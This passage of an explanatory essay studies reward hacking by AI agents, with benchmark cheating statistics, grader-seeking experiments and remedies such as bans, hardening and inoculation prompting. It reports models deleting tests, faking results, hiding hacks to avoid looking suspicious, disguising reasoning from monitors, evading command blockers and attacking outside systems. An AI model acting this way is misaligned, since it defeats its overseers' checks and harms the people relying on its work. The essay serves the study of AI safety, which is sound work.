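Much of the conflict may come from how the studies treat failure. Suppose an agent cheats only when it can't finish a task honestly, finds a shortcut and is willing to use it. A weak agent fails 80 percent of tasks, finds a shortcut in 20 percent of those, and uses half of the shortcuts it finds, so it cheats on 8 percent of tasks. A stronger agent fails only 40 percent but finds a shortcut in 90 percent of those. If it also uses half of them, it cheats on 18 percent of tasks. An agent that is equally good at finding shortcuts and equally willing to use them, but fails only 5 percent of tasks, cheats on about 2 percent. Greater skill can therefore first raise the rate of cheating and then lower it, even if willingness to cheat stays the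 same.

When the researchers make honest success impossible, the weak agent cheats on 10 percent of tasks and each of the two stronger agents cheats on 45 percent. Several CheatBench categories are built this way, which favors agents that are bad at searching. SpecBench favors agents that are good at programming, because its gap includes honest mistakes and stronger models make fewer of them. Neither result is strong evidence about willingness to cheat, but newer models act on more of the clues they find, which is some evidence that willingness has risen.

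That finding rests on only two older models, and they differ a great deal. Across the same four types of task, Phan and colleagues' figures give an average cheating rate of about 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85 percent for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. The averages for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are roughly 56 and 61 percent, too small a difference to show a trend. In creative writing, GPT-5 cheated in 95 percent of runs and Astra in 35 percent.

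Roth and colleagues also report how often each of their twelve models wins the games without cheating. The correlation between how often a model wins honestly and how often it cheats is about 0.33, but it falls to 0.08 when one weak player, Gemma 4, is excluded. Skill at these games therefore barely predicts how often a model cheats at them.

How often a model takes shortcuts may depend more on which company made it than on how capable it is. Claude models had the lowest rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' suite and in AISI's tests. The pattern is weaker on CheatBench, where Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate but Claude Fable 5.1 cheated more often than Muse Spark 1.3. Rates can also fall from one model to its successor. In the nine CheatBench categories that measure cheating directly, Claude Opus 5 averaged 49 percent and Opus 5.5 about 11. The rate fell from 100 percent to zero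 in creative writing, but only from 88 percent to 62 in maths.

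## Does the agent know what was meant?

When a coding agent deletes a failing test, the deletion alone doesn't show what the agent understood. It may not have known that the developer wanted working code. It may have known this, but the knowledge had little effect on what it did. Or it may have tried to do what the developer wanted and concluded that deleting the test was allowed, perhaps because the test looked out of date.

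In this section, an agent *knows* what someone meant if it has that information in a form it can use, and the information *moves* it if a change in the information would change its behaviour. Neither word implies feelings. The three explanations predict different responses:

| Explanation | If someone asks whether the user wanted this | If someone spells out the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know what the user meant | It says yes, or can't tell | It changes course, if it has the skill |
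| It knows but isn't moved | It says no, or lies | It changes little |
| It thinks the shortcut is allowed | It explains why the user would accept it | It stops, if the goal clearly excludes the shortcut |

A lie from an agent that knows better can look just like an honest mistake, so an admission is more informative than a denial.

### Would a clever machine reject an absurd reading?

People argued about this long before coding agents existed. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in which a superintelligent AI that has to maximise human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had made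 a similar objection to the tiny smiling faces in 2006, asking how an AI could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Loosemore mainly argues that an intelligent machine would know its own reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. The scenario in which it plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip works only if, when its programmers tell it that the plan results from a design error, it replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks it could give that reply only if its design treated its conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". That doctrine would contradict what the machine knows about itself. He expects the machine to remove the contradiction by redesigning itself to weigh many considerations at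 once, as human minds do.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013, with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He accepted that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to work out how to make itself safe. But he argued that it would use that ability only if it already cared about safety, so its builders can't leave the job to the AI and have to make it care before it becomes too powerful to control.

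The genie Bensinger had in mind is too obedient, although the slogan can suggest the opposite. It pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it, regardless of what they meant by that goal.

A machine can doubt all its beliefs and still have the wrong goal, which answers the charge of contradiction. If its score measures pleasure, the programmers' protests show that they wanted something else, but not that the drip would score badly. The machine can accept that they wanted something else without changing its plan. Similarly, a coding agent that pursues only a clean test run might agree that the developer wanted a repair and that its own reasoning is often faulty, but neither belief gives it a reason to restore the test.

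Loosemore's argument is stronger if the machine has to interpret its goal. If the goal is whatever the programmers meant by "happiness", their protests are evidence that it has misunderstood them. He also suggests adding code to check the machine's goals against the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called such a check "an extremely good idea" but warned that a machine meant to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before acting would rewire anyone before it had checked. This is a good reply if checking first is a fixed rule, but it doesn't help if the machine maximises approval, because rewiring the programmers would also raise its score.

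### Did language models settle the argument?

Language models usually interpret requests in ordinary words sensibly, although nobody wrote them a definition of what people value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett reconsiders MIRI's older arguments in light of GPT-4, which seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. He argues that putting human values into a form a machine could use to judge outcomes had seemed very hard, and that GPT-4 suggests it is not so hard. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand those values.

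In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He thinks this is possible but less plausible than the simpler explanation that good behaviour generalises from training much as it would in a person. He also says that GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't show that AIs smarter than people will be easy to align.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted an AI would understand what people value. They argued that training corrects an AI's wrong predictions and so pushes its beliefs towards the truth, including about human values, but that nothing comparable pushes its preferences towards human ones. Some critics added that the hard part is to pick out concepts that remain worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for them. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could do this nearly as well as ordinary people. He asked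 his critics to name something people can do that models still couldn't do by 2028.

Barnett is right that a usable judge is an important advance. In EvilGenie, a language model was good at spotting clear cases of cheating, but the agents that cheated also ran on language models. Evidently, a model can recognise a hard-coded answer as cheating and still write one, which is the gap Barnett's critics had in mind. The same agents solved most of the clear problems without hard-coding anything, so the gap doesn't show that good behaviour is usually fake.

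### What do models say about their own cheating?

The clearest answer came from o3. When METR asked whether its plan for the fast numerical code fit the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. A model with a 75 percent chance of answering "no" each time would give ten in a row only about 6 percent of the time, so this is good evidence that o3 could recognise the mismatch on this task.

o3's answers are weaker evidence about what it had in mind while writing the code, because a question about the user's intention suggests that something may be wrong, and a model might work out the answer only once someone asks. But the answers do show that o3 was able to understand what the user wanted, and they count against the idea that it thought the user would approve.

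Other tests with o3 gave similar results. Rogero reproduces METR's finding that asking o3 to use methods the task's designer likely intended did not reduce its cheating. In *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small comparison of five models, o3 gamed its tasks by far the most, often after being told not to.

Written reasoning offers evidence from more models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) reports that models that reveal their reasoning gave explicit rationales in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes. Thaman takes this as a sign that many models treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

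The published examples suggest that the figure mixes different kinds of cases. In one, a model noticed a folder beside some large log files and reasoned that any summaries in it would save time. The folder held the grader's own data, but the instructions didn't mention it, so the model may have thought it was allowed to use it.

Another model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It noticed that the checking program looked only for numbers in the right format, and decided to make up plausible ones because time was short. A third model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. These two models could tell the reported result from the real one, and each gave a reason for preferring the shortcut. But no model claimed in the quoted reasoning that the user would allow it, so the 72 percent doesn't measure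 how often models thought they had permission.

Some models describe their plans more bluntly. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote during training that they "could fudge" a check by making it always return true, and one of them ended its plan with "Let's hack." *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If the model had thought its conduct was allowed, it would have had no reason to hide it.

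### Is written reasoning a reliable guide to motive?

A model's statement that its plan is a hack is strong evidence that it had the relevant information, because it could hardly have written that otherwise. It is harder to establish why it went ahead. Thaman cites research showing that models sometimes rely on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A reason the model does state, such as lack of time, may also have had no effect on its choice.

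The absence of such reasoning is even weaker evidence of what a model knows. On tests of whether models try to please their graders, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent. So at least one in six of these actions came without any written reasoning about the grader. They also cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

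Developers can make the problem worse by penalising a model during training for reasoning that a monitor flags. Rogero reports that the model can then learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

Asking models directly whether they favour users or graders isn't reliable either. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided to side with users over graders, as its developers would want, but it did so because it thought the graders would reward that choice.

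### What happens when the grader and the developer want different things?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether changing a model's beliefs changed its behaviour, rather than relying on the model's own account. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its actions depend on what it believes its grader rewards.

The researchers started with a harmless choice of coding style, whether to build a list with a loop or a more compact expression. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards compact expressions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the opposite. The documents never described how an AI responded to these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

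A model that follows its grader will write compact expressions more often in the first copy than in the second, and a model that follows its users will do the reverse. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates and usually converted it to a scale that adjusts for how common each style already is.

The researchers had first tried documents about only one party's preference, but this didn't work because models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. They also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but three of the four tests showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

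They then applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies of o3 saved at different stages of a training run for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance among those other three changed much less. If later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, that balance should have shifted too. The growth was clear on some tests, but the evidence was mixed on others.

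In the honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

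Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint, but raised them almost 70-fold for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty barely changed its behaviour, but it almost stopped breaking promises when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

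We would expect this of a model that knows what its developers want but gives it little weight. The model may not, however, have remembered the leadership's wishes when it acted. In one published transcript about coding style, it recalled only the grader's preference. In another, it recalled that the leadership objected to broken commitments, called its own plan "explicit deception" and used the tool anyway. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so we can't tell from them how often either happens.

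The model might also have taken the grader's preference as a sign of what OpenAI really wanted. An employee whose company promotes honesty but pays only for finished work might reach a similar conclusion. Setting the grader's preference against the leadership's makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where editing the test files earned reward. The training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents contained nothing about editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b in particular seems to have learned to please its grader in general, as well as to edit test files.

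These results come from short tasks, and the trend during training comes from a single run. The o3 checkpoints weren't the version OpenAI released, so we can't infer from their rates how often the released model would break a promise. The method also took a lot of adjustment, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a failure to find an effect in a new model might be due to the documents.

### Which explanation fits which cases?

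The best explanation for the older cases is that the agents didn't know what people meant. GenProg deleted the files of correct answers, but it had no way to represent what a programmer wants. The same explanation fits the small language models that apparently mistook water for the goal in Island Navigation.

For recent reasoning models on tasks with an obvious purpose, the evidence favours the view that they know what was meant but don't give it enough weight. This evidence comes from o3's answers to METR, models that explicitly planned a hack or hid one, and the late checkpoint's broken promises. It is strongest for models that have had a lot of RL on automatically graded tasks. The late checkpoint still gave some weight to what was meant, since it kept its promise 13 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

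An agent may take a shortcut because it believes the shortcut is allowed. This explanation fits best where the purpose is unclear, as with the unexplained folder in Thaman's benchmark or the ambiguous problems on which Codex hard-coded answers. It may also account for some of the copying in Vaid's experiments, where the system had labelled a teammate's cheat "accepted".

The three explanations are hardest to tell apart when a clear instruction works. GPT-6 Astra cheated far less on CheatBench when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself. That instruction may have corrected the model's assumption that using the planted answers was allowed, or it may have given the model a clue to what the grader would reward.

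## Does forbidding or blocking a shortcut work?

When a coding agent deletes a failing test, the developer can forbid it to delete tests or take away its access to them. But according to an old prediction about AI systems, described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if designers exclude one bad solution, the new best-scoring solution is likely to be a very similar one that the ban doesn't quite cover, not the ordinary solution.

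Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. Its programmers then make it more capable, and it plans to give people heroin. They penalise that, so it plans to give people cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. When they penalise giving people any drug, it considers paying humans to do it, and later an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After they penalise that too, the AI goes back to small helpful chores, and the programmers seem to have succeeded. But as it becomes more capable still, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

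The replacement resembles the banned solution because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains, the AI probably chose the banned behaviour for its high score, and similar behaviour will often score highly too. The replacement can also be just as extreme. In Arbital's example from the cauldron story, an AI that may move no more than 50 kilograms builds other machines to flood the room. Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses switch to one that barely complies.

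### When should a ban fail?

Arbital gives three conditions for the prediction. The agent must be looking for any option that meets some criterion, so that it keeps looking after a ban. It must act in a domain too complicated for its designers to list every similar option. And the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because designers who forbid an agent to play in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the centre. Chess has too many positions to list, but it doesn't meet the third condition. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep banning bad moves.

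A software project meets all three fairly well. Suppose each shortcut has a 90 percent chance of falling under one of the developer's rules. A single shortcut would stay open 10 percent of the time, but with 20 shortcuts, at least one would stay open about 88 percent of the time. The same rules therefore protect less well against an agent that can find more shortcuts.

An open shortcut matters only if the agent prefers it to the intended solution. Suppose an agent takes the route that needs the fewest steps to get a test run with no failures. For the faulty prime checker, deleting the test takes one step, changing its expected answer takes two, adding a special case for 9 takes three, and repairing the loop takes six. If the developer forbids deletion, the agent changes the expected answer. If the developer locks the test file, the agent adds the special case. But if the developer also tests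 many other numbers, a table of special cases might take 40 steps, so the agent repairs the loop.

The developer only had to block enough shortcuts that the easiest one left took more work than the repair. The protection therefore depends on the task. If the repair took 50 steps, the agent would write the table instead.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Arbital that he mostly agreed, but he expected sensible developers to work on other designs. In his view, a system that maximises a goal while ad hoc penalties rule out some bad solutions "looks totally doomed". Developers of coding agents haven't entirely avoided this approach, since they train agents on test scores while blocking the cheats they know about.

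### Is it enough to tell the agent?

Arbital points out that if an AI's concept of a low-value solution matched ours, a single instruction to reach the goal without one would rule out every bad route, so we wouldn't need a long list of bans. Arbital doubted that labelled examples could convey such a concept. Recent language models seem to have something close to it, since o3 could tell METR that its own plan wasn't what the user intended.

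METR's 2025 study tested whether an instruction would then be enough. It ran o3 on one task with the original prompt and with four added instructions. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

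The rates are all multiples of 5 percent, which fits 20 runs per instruction. If so, o3 cheated in three more runs than under the original prompt when asked to use the intended methods (95 percent), and in two fewer when the instruction named reward hacking (70 percent). Rates at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time even if the wording had no effect. So the test is poor evidence that either instruction changed how often o3 cheated, but better evidence that o3 cheated in most runs on this task whatever the instruction.

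Results for newer models are mixed. In its report on February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Rogero adds that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their written reasoning. But one added sentence nearly stopped GPT-6 Astra's cheating on CheatBench, and allowing models to give up sharply reduced gaming in some tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. These results come from different tasks, so they don't show that models are steadily becoming more obedient.

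An instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort and sometimes works very well. But GPT-6 Astra still cheated in 4 percent of runs with the instruction, or about 40 in every 1,000, and the instruction doesn't limit how much damage each cheat can do.

### Is it better to close the loophole?

Thaman tested this by running the same tasks in an ordinary and a hardened environment. The tasks involved several steps of realistic work, such as searching logs or training a small model on a dataset. In the ordinary environment, the agent's workspace contained some of the grader's files, much as it does in some public benchmarks. The hardened environment restricted access to files, protected those that affected the score, checked each step, randomised intermediate results and rejected any output that didn't fit a strict format.

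Averaged over the models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the runs with exploits had succeeded only because of them, the success rate could have fallen by several points.

Blocking the shortcut worked in one of Thaman's examples. An agent had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight commands. Instead, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two commands. After Thaman removed the folder that held the file, o3 did the task honestly. It didn't switch to a similar bad solution as predicted, probably because eight commands is not much work.

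All the hardening measures together reduced exploits by 87.7 percent, but stricter boundaries around the evaluation alone reduced them by only 41.5 percent, and restricted file access alone by 36.9 percent. Some of the measures list what the agent may do, so unlike bans, they don't require the developer to anticipate each cheat. One example is rejecting every output outside a strict format. Arbital similarly recommends restricting advanced AI to approved kinds of strategy, instead of allowing everything except a list of bad ones.

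Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks that offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as much work to solve without them. The median successful run without shortcuts took 23 commands instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is small enough that it could be chance, but it is very unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance. We would expect this pattern if agents compare the effort of a shortcut with the effort of the ordinary solution. A low exploit rate on easy tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict a low rate on harder ones.

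The 0.8 percent figure counts only the exploits that Thaman's automatic rules recognise. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small is compatible with exploits in as many as 6 percent of unflagged runs. Fixed rules are most likely to miss shortcuts that nobody foresaw, so the true reduction may be smaller than the reported one.

### What if the agent keeps learning?

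The models in Thaman's experiment had finished training, so they couldn't get better at evading the protections from one run to the next. An agent still in RL training can improve at evading protections, and Alibaba's Qwen team describes such a case in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

The team trained a coding agent to fix real bugs from open-source projects. Programmers had already fixed these bugs, so a project's stored history could contain the answer. The team took the standard precautions of removing the later history and the project's links to its online original. Later in training, however, the agent found many new ways to get the answer. It tried to restore those links or download another copy of the project.

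Cutting off the internet would have stopped this, but the agent needed access to install software and read documentation. So the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a keyword for network access, and told the agent what was prohibited. After improving this blocker, the team inspected runs by hand and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. The average run also grew from 50 to 130 turns during training with the blocker, which the team interprets as a new ability to work through long tasks.

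The first part of this story is close to what Arbital predicted. The precautions removed one way to copy the answer, and a more capable agent found others. The second part suggests that a broader ban can work, at least for one model over one training run. But the blocker only checks commands for certain words, so an agent allowed to install software could perhaps get the fix by installing a later release of the same project, without using a repository link.

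Such routes can account for much of an agent's apparent success. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63 percent of the successful fixes, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

### Do agents work around obstacles that nobody told them to respect?

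BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its answer file is public but encrypted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, after long and unsuccessful searches on two questions, worked out that it was probably being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. When its web tool couldn't read the file, the model found another copy.

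On 16 other questions, the model tried the same strategy and failed, for instance because a site required a login. In four cases, the search for the benchmark completely replaced the search for the answer, and the model never gave a usable reply. Anthropic hadn't restricted how the model could search, so the model didn't disobey anyone. But the encryption was a fairly clear sign that the benchmark's makers didn't want anyone to look up the answers this way.

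Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a case where blocking worked well. An improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the tests where several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic blocked more sources and ran those 11 questions again. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Unless some of the eight came from leaks that the check missed, the model could answer most of these questions in the intended way, even though it had taken a shortcut when one was available.

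In a far more serious case, OpenAI models under test went far outside their task and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, as well as several other organisations. According to Rogero, models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months before the company noticed. OpenAI then withdrew their access, repaired the flaws they had used and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to use the same system to communicate, and the attacks began shortly afterwards.

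The new way of using the internal system is a good example of a nearest unblocked strategy, but the attacks are not, because they were much more drastic than what OpenAI had blocked. The repairs couldn't undo what the models had already learned from two months of successful exploits.

### What does a successful shortcut teach?

MacDiarmid and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic, trained a model on invented documents and then with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and its misconduct spread to unrelated tests, where it pretended to accept its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Rogero reports that training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

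Later work has not always found such a wide spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that showed no misaligned behaviour on two sets of questions from the Anthropic study. But that model rarely managed to cheat during training, so the experiment is a weak test of how habitual, successful cheating affects a model.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Anthropic researchers, found a narrower pattern. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model then attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even when its instructions put those systems off limits and it had described them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never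 made an unauthorised attack.

But the model seemed to behave well when there was no clear grader. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did sabotage safety research. Both studies found that a learned habit of cheating can lead to serious misconduct, but they differ on whether this happens only when the model is being scored.

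If the behaviour does stay tied to a score, it is hard to detect. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of a problem with their model. Anthropic says its pre-release checks also gave no warning of how badly its models could behave in security tests. It has since added an exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted area, to test whether an agent stops when it has no honest route. Anthropic suspects that better training environments have already helped, but says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

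### Can permission work better than a ban?

Preventing cheating during training was one of three remedies that worked in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. The second was more varied safety training with human feedback. The third, *inoculation prompting*, permits the shortcut instead of forbidding it:

1. The developers add a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable on these tasks.
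2. The agent finds a cheat and earns reward, so training makes it more likely to cheat when it sees that line.
3. Because the agent had permission, training hasn't rewarded it for going against its instructions.
4. The developers leave the line out when the agent does ordinary work.

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test after reading "do whatever makes the tests pass". The reward then reinforces doing what the prompt allows. If the prompt had said "don't touch the tests", the same reward would have reinforced ignoring the developer, which could affect many other tasks. This explanation is plausible, but Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand why the method works. Giving permission also lets developers see which tasks have loopholes, because the agent has no reason to hide a cheat it is allowed to use. By contrast, penalising an agent for revealing that it intends to cheat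 can teach it to hide the intention.

According to the Particle News digest *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment*, inoculation prompting reduced the wider misconduct by roughly 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. The method therefore limits what the agent learns from taking a shortcut but does almost nothing to stop the agent from taking it.

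It is unclear how well this result holds elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of Britain's AI Security Institute, partly replicated the study, but their models misbehaved so rarely, and the margins of error were so wide, that the results reveal little about inoculation prompting.

Rogero also cites evidence of gaps in the method. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) argues that common remedies can hide misconduct until something in the context triggers it. An inoculated model might pass its usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training prompts. A developer in a hurry could write such a prompt by accident, since "I don't care how, just get the tests to pass" is close to permission to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as one layer of protection among several.

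## Can an agent be made to prefer ordinary solutions?

Bans and blocks remove bad routes one at a time. Other proposals change how the agent chooses among the remaining routes, so that it searches less hard or stays closer to familiar behaviour. Their inventors mostly wanted to prevent extreme solutions, and whether these rules would also stop an agent from deleting a failing test is a separate question.

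### Accepting anything good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon coined the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer sets a threshold and accepts any solution that reaches it.

The cauldron AI flooded the workshop because this raised its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. A satisficer with a threshold of 99.9 percent has no reason to prefer the flood. But the flood also clears the threshold, as Arbital points out, so the rule allows it. If 1,000 plans clear the threshold, only one of them is a flood, and the agent picks at random, it floods the workshop once in 1,000 attempts on average. The threshold also has to be set correctly, because at 99.95 percent the flood would qualify but four buckets would not.

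A satisficer might not pick at random, either. Arbital warns that the extreme solution can return if any stage of the agent's thinking ranks plans. Its example is a component that suggests plans while trying to use as little disk space as possible. "Open the tap" takes less space to store than "add four buckets, then shut down safely", so the component might suggest the flood first.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes another way a satisficer can end up choosing extreme solutions. Replacing a satisficer with a maximiser that has the same goal normally can't lower the expected score. So if a satisficer can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its threshold.

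A reader of the post gave an example in which Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he offers her 10. As a satisficer, Sally would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. She can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, because she would then hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

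The example depends on Sally judging each offer separately. If she could judge whole plans, she could decide before the toss to refuse the 9, and would not need to rewrite herself. In less contrived cases, Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, not that it would prefer it. An acceptable plan is still a real danger if it is easy to find. Another reader objected that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses between two acceptable options, and most of the disagreement comes from this gap in the definition.

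### Do language models respect a bounded goal?

A developer might try to prevent extreme solutions by telling a language model how much is enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models played simple 100-step text simulations, ten times each, and received their full history and rewards at every step.

In one simulation, each of two models had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. Random changes pushed the quantity up or down, and the model could only add to it or wait. Adding a unit earned 1 point, but whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points per unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the quantity near its target.

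When they had to manage two independent quantities, both models sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity and finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another, it added more and more and ended almost 11,000 units too high. On step 98 of that run, it earned 320 points for the units it added and lost more than 106,000 for being far above the target.

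In another simulation, the model had ten units per step to divide between two stores, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the same store. On the last step, it gained less than 1 point and lost 460 by doing this. A hint about balance in the instructions improved results, but in some runs the model still put everything into one store.

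The behaviour the designers wanted also scored best, so none of this is specification gaming. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on a habit of maximising, or may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The run that ended 11,000 units too high supports the second idea, since most of the model's additions were exactly 5 larger than the one before.

The study shows that a model can understand a bounded goal, pursue it competently and then drift away from it. A 20-step test would have missed the drift in several of the published runs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns by reading the logs and published selected runs without overall failure rates, so the study doesn't establish how often the drift happens. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may not drift in the same way.

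### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an exact rule for how an agent should choose among good options. Her *quantiliser* starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, for instance how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q (the top tenth for a 0.1-quantiliser), and picks from these at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

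The rule limits how much harm a bad score can do. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Because the quantiliser keeps only a fraction q of the base distribution, it has to scale up what remains by 1/q to make the probabilities add to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

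Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the score ignores. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution)/q

Nobody has to know which actions are costly. It is enough that ordinary behaviour is cheap on average.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 does 100 units of harm and the others do none. Ordinary behaviour then does 0.1 units of harm on average, so a 0.1-quantiliser does at most 1 unit on average. If the score ranks the harmful plan first, a maximiser always chooses it and does 100 units of harm. The quantiliser chooses it one time in 100, which averages exactly 1 unit, so the bound can't be any tighter.

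To see what a designer gains, suppose also that the harmless plans' benefits follow the standard normal distribution, that the score ranks these plans correctly, and that the harmful plan has no benefit.

| q | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
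| 0.1 | 1% | 1.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.4 | 10 | −7.6 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.0 | 100 | −100 |

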